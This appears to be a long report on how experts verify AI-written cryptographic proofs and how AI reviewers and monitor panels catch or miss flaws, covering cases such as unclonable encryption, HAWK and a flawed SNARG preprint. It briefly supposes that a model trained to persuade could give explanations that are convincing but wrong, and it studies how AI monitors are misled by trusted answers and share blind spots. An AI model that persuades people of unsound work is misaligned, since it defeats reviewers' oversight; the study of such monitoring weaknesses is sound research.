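In 2025, researchers were still testing language models on exam problems in cryptography. *AICrypto* (2025), a benchmark that included 18 proof problems, found that the best models matched or surpassed human experts on routine proofs but struggled with abstract concepts and multi-step reasoning. By July 2026, a model had found security proofs that specialists had been looking for.

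The proofs concern unclonable encryption, which relies on the fact that nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. A sender encrypts one bit as a quantum state. An attacker intercepts it and splits it in any way between two receivers, Bob and Charlie, who can't communicate with each other. Both then learn the key and try to recover the bit. They can both be right half the time by agreeing on a guess in advance, so the aim is to stop them from doing noticeably better. Earlier schemes were inefficient, gave weaker guarantees or needed extra assumptions.

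According to Hall's *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem*, Seyoon Ragavan of MIT and Amit Sahai of UCLA both heard a talk in July that raised the question of whether an efficient scheme exists without such assumptions. Ragavan worked on it alone, and Sahai worked with Prabhanjan Ananth. Both teams used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and submitted their papers three hours apart.

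Ragavan (2026), in *Efficient Unclonable Encryption from Pauli Eigenstates*, proves that if the encrypted state has n quantum bits, Bob and Charlie both succeed with probability at most

1/2 + 1/2 × √(2ⁿ / (4ⁿ − 1)).

With 100 quantum bits, this is only about 2⁻⁵¹ more than they can get by guessing.

The proof's main idea requires no quantum theory. Let p be the probability that Bob is right, q the probability that Charlie is right and d the probability that they disagree. Since the message is a single bit, they disagree exactly when one of them is right and the other wrong. The probability that both are right is therefore (p + q − d) / 2. To prove the scheme secure, it is enough to show that if Bob and Charlie each do well, they must disagree often.

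One lemma bounds a product of two mathematical objects that measure Bob's and Charlie's separate success. Even with this bound, each of them can do much better than guessing. The attacker could toss a coin to decide which receiver gets the whole state, and leave the other to guess. Each receiver would be right three-quarters of the time and they would disagree half the time, so both would be right with probability (3/4 + 3/4 − 1/2) / 2 = 1/2. The scheme is still secure against this strategy, but a proof that stopped at the lemma would have a gap like the one in OCB2's proof, where a true lemma did not support the conclusion. Ragavan explains why the lemma is not enough and adds the step that accounts for disagreement.

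These proofs provide no evidence that AI arguments are already too hard for people to evaluate. Ragavan calls his proof "intricate but completely elementary". He also influenced how readable it was. In the first few rounds, the AI agents relied mostly on sum-of-squares bounds, an established technique, and made slow progress. Ragavan pushed them to look for a proof using simpler bounds, and they found a complete one in the sixth round. He then reorganized the draft and added informal explanations. Some future results may have no proof that a person can follow, but for now this is conjecture.

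The two papers support the concern about correlated work. Ragavan describes Ananth and Sahai's construction and proof as "essentially identical" to his own, apart from the presentation and the proof of one lemma. The work was this similar even though Ragavan directed the model in two-hour stretches, while Ananth and Sahai used it in a custom system that helps models propose and criticize solutions.

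But factors other than shared training could also explain this. Both teams started from the same question, and the construction closely resembles one that other researchers had already published. In a later joint paper, *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption*, Ananth, Ragavan and Sahai (2026) mention a third team that had independently studied a family of schemes including theirs. Human researchers often converge on the same idea too. Still, if the model had made a subtle error, both papers could easily have contained it, and readers might have taken the papers' agreement as confirmation.

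The danger grows when a decision depends on many pieces of AI work. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each provide evidence that a new AI system is safe. Suppose each paper has a 20% chance of being misleading. If these chances were independent, all ten would be misleading about once in ten million cases (0.2¹⁰). But if all ten share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and a false assumption would make every paper misleading, the risk is at least 5%, about half a million times higher. Human papers share assumptions too, as shown by the proofs that repeated the false step in the Boneh–Franklin proof, but using one model for everything adds another source of shared error.

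We can't tell from published successes how often AI-written security proofs are wrong. Ragavan reports weaker bounds from the early rounds, but researchers seldom publish the false proofs that a model gives them along the way. We also don't know how often errors in AI-written security proofs are caught.

### Questioning an AI author

An AI author is in some ways easier to review than a human one. Authors at Eurocrypt 2026 had five days to respond to their reviews, and a referee who kept asking for more detail would soon have annoyed them. Ragavan could check the model's progress every two hours and redirect it whenever he liked.

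A reviewer can also ask an AI for a new proof, which few human authors would write just to reassure a referee. Coladangelo, Liu and Xie (2026), in *Unclonable encryption from BB84 states*, gave GPT the two July papers and asked it to prove the security of a scheme that uses simpler quantum states. It returned a correct proof. They then asked for a different proof that used a particular kind of reduction, and it found that too. A second proof by a different method is better evidence than a second reading of the first, because a false step in one need not affect the other.

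It is also easier to demand smaller steps from an AI system than from human authors. Bellare and colleagues left every proof out of the conference version of their paper on RSA screening, and other authors have omitted details because of page limits. An AI system can write out each condition of a lemma every time it uses the lemma and explain why the condition holds. For OCB2, this would have meant checking the two rules for encryption and also for decryption, where the proof failed. However, this makes proofs longer, and long proofs also exhaust readers.

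Finally, experts can hold AI work to a stricter standard of evidence. In July 2026, Anthropic published two attacks found by its model Claude Mythos, one on HAWK, a signature scheme, and an improved one on a reduced version of AES, a standard cipher. Green notes that the HAWK result is very easy to verify, because anyone can run the code for a few hours against a weakened version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the keys. The AES result is a subtler improvement in speed and is harder to check. A machine-checked proof can help in such cases, but experts often still have to check that the theorem is stated correctly.

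These advantages depend on what the reviewer asks for. A longer explanation can be as persuasive and as wrong as the original, particularly if training rewarded the model for convincing people. Asking the same model whether it is sure adds little. The reviewer learns more by asking for something they can check separately, such as a smaller step, a worked case or an alternative proof. Checking it also takes expert time, even if running the model costs almost nothing.

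Coladangelo and colleagues expect that part of a researcher's future role will be to help people understand proofs that AI systems discover. They wrote their own paper partly to do this, looking for a satisfying explanation of why the encryption is secure. Such work could expose errors that a line-by-line check would miss, because someone who understands why a theorem is true is more likely to notice when a step doesn't fit.

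### How experts reviewed AI results in late 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, according to *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026).

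The 0.4% withdrawal rate (three out of 722) is not an error rate, because it counts only errors that led to a withdrawal within a day. The flaws in the ten notable security proofs took years to surface. The withdrawals were caused by a sign error, which is an ordinary human mistake, so in this case a reviewer did not need to recognize anything strange. If the three manuscripts all relied on the same faulty step, they would also be an example of one mistake spreading through several pieces of AI work.

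Three weeks later, OpenAI released a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of mathematical questions. A program had already checked the proof. A committee of five outside experts accepted it in November, within five weeks of its release. Its members, Douglas, Gross and colleagues, also criticized OpenAI in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) for not properly crediting the earlier human work behind the proof.

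Five specialists are more than one result usually gets in conference review. The criticism about credit also shows why experts can be useful even when a program has checked every step. A proof checker can't identify whose ideas a proof uses, but a specialist who recognizes them also knows which earlier work to compare the proof with.

Cryptographers organized a standing group, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), to review advances in breaking encryption and advise on how to disclose them and warn those affected. Its 21 members, who serve in a personal capacity, include Green and Dan Boneh, whose identity-based encryption had a flawed proof. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reported its launch on 29 November, when people online were speculating that AI had broken widely used encryption. No public evidence had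 confirmed a practical break.

The group's first statement, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), covered a collection of Anthropic's results on lattice-based encryption, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic shared the results with several members on 16 November and the statement appeared on 30 November, so the reviewers had 14 days, compared with up to 67 for Eurocrypt referees before the authors replied.

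Anthropic's main claim was a faster quantum algorithm for certain problems about module lattices, which have extra algebraic structure that makes encryption more efficient. Two US government standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use these lattices. For a lattice with a fixed number of structured components, each of size n, the algorithm takes about n^(O(log n)) steps, where the O means that the formula omits a constant factor in the exponent.

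That constant makes an enormous difference. The standards use n = 256. With logarithms to base 2 and a constant of 1, the formula gives 256⁸ = 2⁶⁴ steps, which would be alarming. With a constant of 16, it gives 2¹⁰²⁴, which is far out of reach. CIRG estimated that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against the smallest versions of the standards. The standards also achieve higher security by adding components while keeping n at 256, so they don't grow in the way the theorem describes.

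A reader could accept the theorem and still draw the wrong conclusion about ML-KEM, much as people drew overly strong conclusions from the theorem about HMAC. Users most urgently needed to know what the result meant for deployed systems, and working that out took judgment as well as mathematics. CIRG recommended continuing the move to the new standards, choosing their highest practical security levels, and developing alternatives based on other mathematics. It also thought it reasonable to expect the attack to improve soon.

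The statement is explicitly an initial assessment, and it does not report that anyone had checked all of Anthropic's proofs. The group used AI models to optimize the attack and estimate the resources it would require, so it relied partly on AI to evaluate AI work. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits, Ryan (2026) expected the consequences for the standards to take "weeks or months to sort out, not days".

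CIRG also asked AI laboratories to report what they had tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they had put into each. This would help because the published record mostly contains successes. A system that survived a thousand serious attempts deserves more trust than one that nobody tested, but outsiders can't tell them apart if laboratories publish only their successes.

Outside experts don't always get to see the work. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the findings did not affect the post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice results. They had reported the findings to the US government and restricted access, and they did not publish their methods. Secrecy gives users time to switch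 to other systems, but most cryptographers have to take the findings on trust. Earlier errors came to light because somebody outside the original team could read the proof.

### More manuscripts than reviewers

Besides their four main reasons, Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI systems can produce research faster than people can review it. More output means more errors, and rushed reviewers will catch a smaller share of them. The available figures support this concern.

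OpenAI's 722 manuscripts outnumber the 675 submissions that the Eurocrypt 2026 conference received. Reviewing each one three times would take 2,166 reports, or about 22 from each of a hundred reviewers. Reviewers are also not interchangeable, since an expert on lattices may be unable to judge a proof in geometry.

About 45% of OpenAI's manuscripts came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). That leaves about 400 without it. If one specialist took a week to check each of these carefully, checking them all would take more than eight working years. A group the size of CIRG could finish in about 19 weeks if its members had the right expertise and did nothing else. Ragavan's agents, by contrast, found their proof in six rounds of roughly two hours each.

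If reviewers can read only a randomly chosen share of papers, the share of all errors they catch falls in proportion. Suppose they now read every paper and catch half of the errors. If output grows fivefold while the number of reviewers and the time they spend on each paper stay the same, they will read only a fifth of the papers and catch only 10% of all errors. This happens even if AI mistakes are no harder to spot than human ones.

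Reviewers can concentrate on results that people are about to rely on, as CIRG did, rather than choosing papers at random, and leave the rest until someone needs them. This works only if later users know which results nobody has checked. Otherwise, a large body of unread AI proofs could create the same false confidence as OCB2's proofs did.

The best-known specialists are also in demand for several of these tasks at once. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a cryptographer at MIT, commented on drafts of Ragavan's paper in the summer and was a member of CIRG by the end of November. Ananth told Hall that when someone mentions an open problem, researchers now first see whether GPT can solve it. Someone who can tell whether a proof is right then has to read every apparent solution.

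## Can AI reviewers find the errors that experts miss?

Specialists would have less to read if AI systems could check proofs, not just write them. In 2026, AI systems found errors that human readers had missed in several cryptography papers, including errors in security proofs. It is harder to tell how many errors the same systems missed.

### The Gemini case

The most detailed account concerns a preprint in which Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev claimed to have built a new kind of SNARG, or succinct non-interactive argument. A SNARG lets a computer convince others that the result of a long calculation is right by sending them a very short certificate. A phone could use one to check work it had handed to a cloud server. Existing SNARGs rely on idealized hash functions, unusual assumptions or extremely complicated techniques. Guan and Yogev's version needed only the assumption that a problem called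 learning with errors, the basis of much lattice-based encryption, is hard. For decades, researchers had wanted a SNARG based on a standard assumption.

As Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2026) describe in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini*, researchers gave the preprint to an internal Google model as an experiment. A simple request to check a proof often produces a superficial review or invented errors, so they told the model to work in five steps:

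1. Write a review that covers only errors and possible improvements.
2. Criticize that review, verify every derivation and make sure that each claimed error is real and substantive.
3. Revise the review.
4. Criticize it again, and check that it covers the whole paper, including the appendices.
5. Write the final review.

The model could call a proof complete only if it had verified every step, and it had to tag any gap or unproved assumption. The model's fourth step was to go through the appendices, which conference referees often don't have to read.

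The final review found a mismatch between a definition and a construction. Guan and Yogev used a component called a shadow, a short digest of a much longer proof. A verifier can check the longer proof by reading only a few places in it. The procedure for making the shadow uses random numbers. The definition required perfect consistency, so if two valid proofs look the same in the places the verifier reads, their shadows must match for every random choice. The construction achieved only statistical consistency, which guarantees a match for nearly every random choice.

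A security proof has to cover attackers who search for the exceptions, even if an honest user might never encounter one. This proof assumed that only one shadow was possible. That follows from perfect consistency but not from statistical consistency, so the reduction fails. OAEP's proof had a similar problem, since it established one version of a property but needed another.

The researchers sent the model's critique to two cryptographers, Aayush Jain and Zhengzhong Jin, who reviewed the paper independently and confirmed the flaw. They noted that the model had also raised other, less relevant issues. Guan and Yogev accepted the finding and added a note to their preprint saying that the proof of the main theorem had a gap. They also helped write the published account, so Google is not its only source.

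Woodruff and colleagues call the flaw fatal because the security proof doesn't work without perfect consistency. But nobody has shown that the theorem is false, and it may still be possible to build a SNARG from learning with errors another way.

The model found a decisive error that two specialists had missed in their own work. No referee had approved the preprint, so the case doesn't show that the model did better than a program committee. One success also can't establish how often the procedure works. Google's tool for STOC authors used a similar approach, but the survey of those authors counted only the errors the tool found, not the ones it missed.

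### Other discoveries in 2026

An AI system can also expose a flawed proof by breaking the scheme that the proof covers. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 191 tasks, each of which was to break a cryptographic scheme. Most of the schemes were unsuccessful entries in NIST competitions. Claude Mythos 5 found an attack on KINDI, a lattice-based encryption scheme whose published proof was supposed to establish security against chosen-ciphertext attack. The attack exposed an error in the proof that, as far as Fluri and colleagues know, nobody had reported before.

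*AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Naskrecki, 2026) reports that eight published constructions fail at their stated parameters or do not meet their claims. One is a commitment scheme, which should prevent people from changing a value after committing to it. Another is a voting protocol that should let voters make fake receipts, indistinguishable from real ones, to deceive anyone who pressures them. Some constructions reveal or erase a mathematical relation that they are supposed to hide. In others, the argument relies on random values from a different distribution than the one claimed. The underlying hardness assumptions held, but the constructions failed because of how they used those assumptions, much as OCB2 failed by using a sound lemma outside its conditions.

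Lukasz Olejnik, who developed the method with Naskrecki, has no doctorate in mathematics or cryptography. His *AI grinding* describes how he examined a paper on homomorphic encryption, which allows computers to calculate with encrypted data. The refereed journal *IACR Communications in Cryptology* received the paper in May and published it in August. That same month, on his first day examining it, Olejnik found that its claimed reduction did not work. For some of the error distributions the paper allowed, the noise meant to hide the secret disappeared. This is better evidence than the Gemini case that AI can find errors that referees miss, because the paper had passed expert review. Olejnik also found the flaw quickly, whereas most of the earlier ones took years to surface.

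The signature scheme HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years in a NIST competition. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 to find a weakness that reduces the expected number of steps needed to break the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended security, and short keys were much of its appeal. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, reports that the designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme. The weakness was in the hard problem behind HAWK, so rechecking the steps of a proof would not have revealed it. Green observes that the attack used specialists' existing tools more thoroughly and required no fundamentally new mathematics.

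### Why proofs are harder to audit than software

A developer can often check a reported bug by running the program on the suspect input and seeing whether it crashes. Mai, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI Agents Find Flaws in Cryptographic Proofs?* that proofs have no equivalent check. To decide whether a reported flaw is real, an expert has to reason about the assumptions, the definition of an attack, the reduction and the probability bounds.

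Some claims about proofs come with clear evidence that is easy to check. Woodruff and colleagues describe a conjecture about distributing items that arrive in random order. Their AI model refuted it with an example of three items, which can arrive in six orders. The conjecture implies that a certain quantity, added up over the six orders, is at most 121.8, but in the example the total is 122.6. Anyone who can follow the definitions can check this with a calculator, without trusting the model or understanding how it found the example.

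A practical attack is similarly easy to check. In CryptanalysisBench, a model submits a program that tries to break a scheme, and the benchmark reruns it with fresh random values. If the program wins under the formal definition of an attack, the scheme is broken, and no human has to grade the answer. But this works only for attacks that a computer can finish. Anthropic's improved attack on a reduced version of AES would take far too long to run, so researchers had to check the argument on paper.

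A working attack also doesn't show which step of the proof is wrong, or even whether any step is. Fluri and colleagues found that models broke some schemes by exploiting software weaknesses where the specification had left out details that mattered for security. Such an attack may not contradict the theorem. A proof can also be wrong even though nobody can break the system. In at least six of the ten notable cases that Koblitz and Menezes list, the papers that exposed the flaw showed no practical attack. An AI reviewer that reported only flaws it could demonstrate with a working attack would have missed those flaws.

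No program can easily confirm these flaws, so researchers have to supply the judgment. Mai and colleagues have built a proof-auditing system called A0 that relies on three documents, which they call books. An audit playbook guides the search for flaws. For each test case, an answerbook lists flaws that the system should find. A grading playbook sets out how much credit a reported flaw deserves. When the books don't cover a case, human experts settle it, and the books are updated to reflect their decision.

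The grading rules matter because a reviewer can be partly right. A report might identify the flawed lemma but give the wrong reason, or describe a real problem that is not in the answerbook. Without a rule for such cases, two graders could reach different catch rates from the same reports. Experts must also be able to correct the answerbook, or a system that found a new flaw would lose credit for it. Mai and colleagues believe that A0 is the first proof-auditing system with explicit grading rules that experts revise in this way.

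*Agent-Based Auditing of Mathematical Proofs in Research Papers* describes another approach, a system that maps how a proof's definitions, lemmas and theorems depend on one another. It then checks individual steps, compares the parts for consistency and searches for counterexamples. This seems well suited to finding errors in the connections between parts, like the one in OCB2's proof. But it would not have found the Bluetooth error unless someone had also given it the Bluetooth specification.

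### False alarms and the time they take

Experts have to sort the real errors AI reviewers report from the false alarms, and few figures exist on how many false alarms these reviewers raise in security proofs. The closest comes from Bianchi and colleagues' study of machine learning papers, in which people confirmed 83% of the AI-reported mistakes they examined. The other 17% were false alarms or claims they could not confirm.

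Software provides a more detailed example, although bugs are generally easier to confirm than proof flaws. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues used an AI agent to search more than 100 popular software packages. The agent produced 984 bug reports. The researchers checked 50 by hand and found that 56% described valid bugs, but only 32% described bugs worth reporting to the developers. When they had the model rank all the reports, 86% of the top-ranked ones were valid and 81% were worth reporting.

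In a later round with a newer model, three human experts reviewed the highest-priority reports at an average of one hour per bug. At that rate, reviewing all 984 original reports would take about 25 working weeks. The ranking would cut the review time for each bug worth reporting from about three hours to about an hour and a quarter, at least for the reports near the top.

Careful screening didn't remove every false alarm. Maaz and colleagues sent five particularly interesting reports to developers, and one was wrong. The agent had reported that a function for calculating the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday, but the developers explained that this was intentional because the function handles different calendars. Someone checking a proof faces the same difficulty when what looks like a mistake follows a convention that only specialists know.

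Checking a result in cryptography can take weeks. Claude Mythos Preview developed the AES attack in a week, and two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. They were not cryptographers, and the several hundred hours they spent included learning the subject and preparing the paper, so a specialist would presumably have been faster. Even so, Anthropic reports that its researchers have spent most of their time in recent months verifying Claude's results.

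Whether AI review saves experts time depends on how long each report takes to check. Suppose that 12 of 100 proofs are wrong, and that an AI reviewer flags 60% of the wrong ones but also 20% of the sound ones. It will flag about 25 proofs, of which only about 7 are wrong. If an expert needs one working day to check each report, checking them all takes 25 days. If each report takes 20 days, checking them all takes 500 days, as long as reading all 100 proofs at five days each.

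False alarms are a bigger problem when errors are rare. If only 2 of the 100 proofs were wrong, the same reviewer would flag about 21 proofs, and only one of those would contain an error. A figure such as "83% of reports were correct" therefore doesn't necessarily apply to another set of papers. Bianchi and colleagues' checker had plenty of real mistakes to find, most of them minor. A search for serious flaws in well-studied proofs would probably produce a larger share of false alarms.

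One remedy is to have the AI system do more of the sorting. Olejnik says the hard part is "getting rid of bad ideas". In the method he developed with Naskrecki, agents generate and test ideas before a person sees them. Each candidate must include an exact example of the failure, the code that produced it and a control, which is a comparable test where the failure should not appear. A researcher then decides whether the evidence shows a broken scheme, a lesser defect or a gap in what the authors covered. This spares people from reading vague objections, but such a strict filter could discard a correct report of a missing argument if the agents can't produce an example of the harm it causes.

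### Right answers and wrong arguments

AI reviewers may also be less likely to notice a bad argument when they know that its conclusion is correct. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, using 237 solutions by three AI models to 79 difficult physics questions. The errors were the models' own, not planted. Of the solutions, 130 had a correct answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 reached the correct answer through flawed reasoning.

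Eight models acted as monitors and judged whether each solution contained an error. One of them had also written some of the solutions. In one condition, the monitors saw only the question and the solution. In another, they also saw the correct answer, with a warning that a correct answer does not guarantee sound reasoning. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the share of flawed solutions they flagged and the share of sound ones they passed, was 64% without the correct answer and 80% with it, compared with 50% for guessing.

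Nearly all of the improvement in finding errors came from solutions with wrong answers, where the monitors caught 30 percentage points more of the errors. When the answer was right but the reasoning was flawed, they caught 8 points fewer. There were only 24 such solutions, too few to establish that the trusted answer made the monitors worse (95% confidence interval: a loss of 20 points to a gain of 3). Still, these results show that the overall score can rise sharply with no sign that the monitors got better at finding errors behind correct answers.

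Yeadon and colleagues then told seven of the monitors that the wrong answers in flawed solutions were correct. The share of these solutions that the monitors flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they had no answer. When the researchers told the monitors that a wrong answer was correct for 50 sound solutions, false alarms rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the monitors claimed to have found an error in a step before the conclusion, although there was none.

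Trusted answers can be wrong. Of the 99 questions that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed closely, 16 had official answers that were incorrect or physically impossible, which the researchers corrected before testing the monitors. The labels for flawed reasoning are also uncertain. Physicists and a separate AI review disagreed about a fifth of the time on whether a solution contained an error, and the lead author had to settle the label for 16 of the 24 solutions that matter most here.

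The weakness may be smaller on easier problems. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash detected 93.5% of reasoning errors in AI-written solutions to competition mathematics problems when the final answer was wrong, and 83% when it was right. The model was therefore about 2.6 times as likely to miss an error when the answer was right.

A flawed proof of a true theorem poses the same difficulty. OAEP's original proof was incomplete, but its conclusion was true for RSA. A reviewer who trusted that conclusion would have had little reason to question the missing implication, and a search for attacks would have found nothing to contradict the theorem. Trusting a conclusion can mislead people too, as it did Inoue and Minematsu at first with OCB2.

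It would be sensible to have an AI model review a proof before telling it whether experts accept the theorem. This is difficult for famous results, because the model has probably read about them during training. The person running the review could still ask about one lemma at a time and withhold the name of the system being proved secure, but this would make errors in the connections between lemmas harder to see.

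### Finding some errors and having a known catch rate

The discoveries of 2026 show that AI systems find some errors that experts miss. We can't calculate what fraction of errors the systems catch, because nobody knows how many they overlooked in the papers they examined. Finding eight failed constructions would be an impressive result if those papers contained ten serious errors, but a poor one if they contained two hundred.

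Not knowing the catch rate matters little when an AI system reports a specific error. Jain and Jin could check the flaw in the SNARG paper without knowing how often the model was right about other papers. The catch rate matters much more when the system reports no errors. Suppose that 12% of a set of proofs are wrong and that the AI reviewer raises no false alarms. If it catches 60% of the errors, a proof that it passes still has about a 5% chance of being wrong. If it catches only 10%, the chance is about 11%, barely lower than the 12% before the review.

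A few experiments count both successes and failures. Bianchi and colleagues' checker found 60% of planted errors, well above the 20% to 35% chance that one human reviewer catches a particular serious error. But these figures come from different papers and different errors, so they don't show that the checker is better than an expert. CryptanalysisBench includes 49 schemes that people had already found practical attacks on, and the models broke between 32 and 42 of them (65% to 86%). That measures how well models find attacks on schemes with known weaknesses, which is easier to score than finding flaws in proofs.

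The benchmark's figures may also be too high, because the models could have read about the attacks during training. Fluri and colleagues examined the records of successful attempts and found that models had often discovered a different weakness or a variation on the known attack. This suggests that the models were doing more than remembering, but it doesn't remove the concern. Any test that used the famous flaws in OAEP, XLS or OCB2 would have the same problem, since several papers and blog posts explain what went wrong.

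A test that allows little computing could make AI reviewers look worse than they are. Fluri and colleagues found that when models failed to break a scheme with a known weakness, they had usually identified the right kind of attack but ran out of computing before they could turn it into working code. Claude Mythos 5 did considerably better than the other models when it had enough computing time. An AI reviewer's catch rate depends on how much computing it uses, just as a human reviewer's depends on whether they spend two hours or two weeks on a paper, so any reported rate has to specify the amount of computing.

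The most useful figure would be the chance that an AI reviewer catches an error that experts have missed. This can be much lower than its overall catch rate if it tends to catch the same errors they do. To measure it, researchers could collect refereed proofs whose flaws became public only after the model's training ended, mix them with comparable proofs that have machine-checked versions, and count the flaws the model finds and the false alarms it raises. They would have to repeat the test for each new model, since a rate measured on the Gemini model that reviewed the SNARG preprint may already be out of date.

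## Can panels, critique and debate make scarce expert time go further?

AI reviewers that each catch a modest share of errors could still be useful if several of them together caught most errors. How much they help depends on whether they miss the same errors, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 proofs, 100 of them flawed, and each reviewer catches half of the flawed proofs. If three reviewers work independently, each flawed proof has a 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/8, chance of being missed by all three, so about 12 get through.

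Now suppose 40 of the flaws lie in a blind spot that all three reviewers share. To keep the average catch rate at one half, each reviewer must catch 50 of the other 60. Together, the three miss (1/6)³ of those 60, which is less than one flaw, but they miss all 40 in the blind spot. More than three times as many flawed proofs get through as when the reviewers miss flaws independently. Testing the reviewers one at a time would not reveal the problem, because each catches 50 flaws in both cases. It shows up only when a second reviewer reads the same proofs and finds about 8 new flaws instead of 25.

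Each reviewer also wrongly objects to 5% of the 900 sound proofs. At least one of the three will object to about 14% of them (1 − 0.95³), so experts will check about 128 sound proofs unnecessarily. Sending a proof to experts only when two reviewers object would avoid most of these checks.

| Rule for sending a proof to experts | Flaws missed, independent reviewers | Flaws missed, shared blind spot | Sound proofs sent |
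|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, who objects | 50 | 50 | 45 |
| Three reviewers, at least one objects | 12 | 40 | 128 |
| Three reviewers, at least two object | 50 | 44 | 7 |

Requiring two objections removes all the benefit of extra reviewers when the reviewers are independent, but it misses few additional flaws when they share a large blind spot, because they mostly find the same flaws.

If the panel reports only that it suspects a flaw, the experts have to find it themselves. In the independent case, they receive about 88 flawed proofs mixed in with the 128 sound ones. If they have a one-third chance of finding a particular error, they will wrongly clear about 58 of the 88. Together with the 12 that the panel missed, about 71 of the original 100 flaws go undetected. Experts would probably read more carefully if they knew that a panel had objected, but knowing where to look would help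 them much more.

### How many opinions a panel of AI judges is worth

AI judges share many of their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and the most common label counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, Kohli would have expected less than one such pair.

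Kohli estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth with a formula from survey sampling:

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ].

k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. Kohli measured a φ of 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to n = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation would hardly help, since n cannot exceed 1/φ, about 2.6.

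Agreement among the nine was therefore much weaker evidence than it seemed. When they were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On another set of sentences, the best model beat the panel, 84.2% to 77.7%. Choosing models from different developers did little to help, and the pair with the most similar errors was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

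Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 independent judges. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be worth four to six. These figures are for short classification tasks, and judges' errors could be more or less correlated on proofs.

Other studies of AI judges had similar results. *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well small language models judge whether answers are correct. The best of ten three-model juries scored only 0.06 percentage points above the best single model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with Jev, a cheaper and faster decision model. The researchers examined 83 cases in which Jev was confident and wrong. In 82 of them, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer. Some of these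 apparent errors could instead be mistakes in the official answers, like those Yeadon and colleagues found in physics questions.

Better ways of combining votes can't recover much of the information the judges lack. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* warns that methods that assume the judges are independent can produce confident but wrong verdicts, and offers methods that model the dependence. Of the established methods Kohli tested, the stable ones closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one, even when they could learn from the correct answers.

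Engineers met this problem long before AI judges existed. In a well-known experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written independently from one specification, and the versions failed together far more often than chance would predict. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply a standard model of such failures to AI auditors. If a share γ of flaws escapes every reviewer for a common reason, and each reviewer independently misses a share q of the rest, then k reviewers together miss

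γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ.

In the illustrative example, γ is 0.4 and q is 1/6. Adding reviewers shrinks only the part of the formula that contains q, so a panel whose members share the blind spot will always miss at least 40% of the flaws. One reviewer without the blind spot who caught half of that 40% would help more than a hundred reviewers who shared it. The model overstates how much such a reviewer would help, because it assumes that reviewers with nothing in common make unrelated errors, when some flaws are hard for everyone to find.

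A larger panel would be most useful for errors like the one in RSA screening, where a reader only had to think of a repeated message. It would have helped less with the Bluetooth error, because specialists routinely treated an elliptic curve as an abstract group and AI models learn from what specialists write.

### Pointing the expert to the flaw

In critique, a model lists possible flaws and an expert checks only those. The overall catch rate is the chance that the model points to the real flaw multiplied by the chance that the expert recognizes it. If the model finds 60% of flaws and the expert confirms 90% of those, the catch rate is 54%. If the expert confirmed only 56% of them, it would be about one-third, no better than the upper estimate for one unaided reviewer. Even a perfect expert couldn't raise the rate above 60% without reading the rest of the proof.

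A critic therefore has to identify the flaw as well as detect that one exists. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) measured both abilities in *FindTheFlaws*. They assembled five collections of long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban (a constructed language). Experts checked the solutions and recorded where or why the flawed ones went wrong. Models then had to judge whether a solution was sound and, if it was flawed, identify the error.

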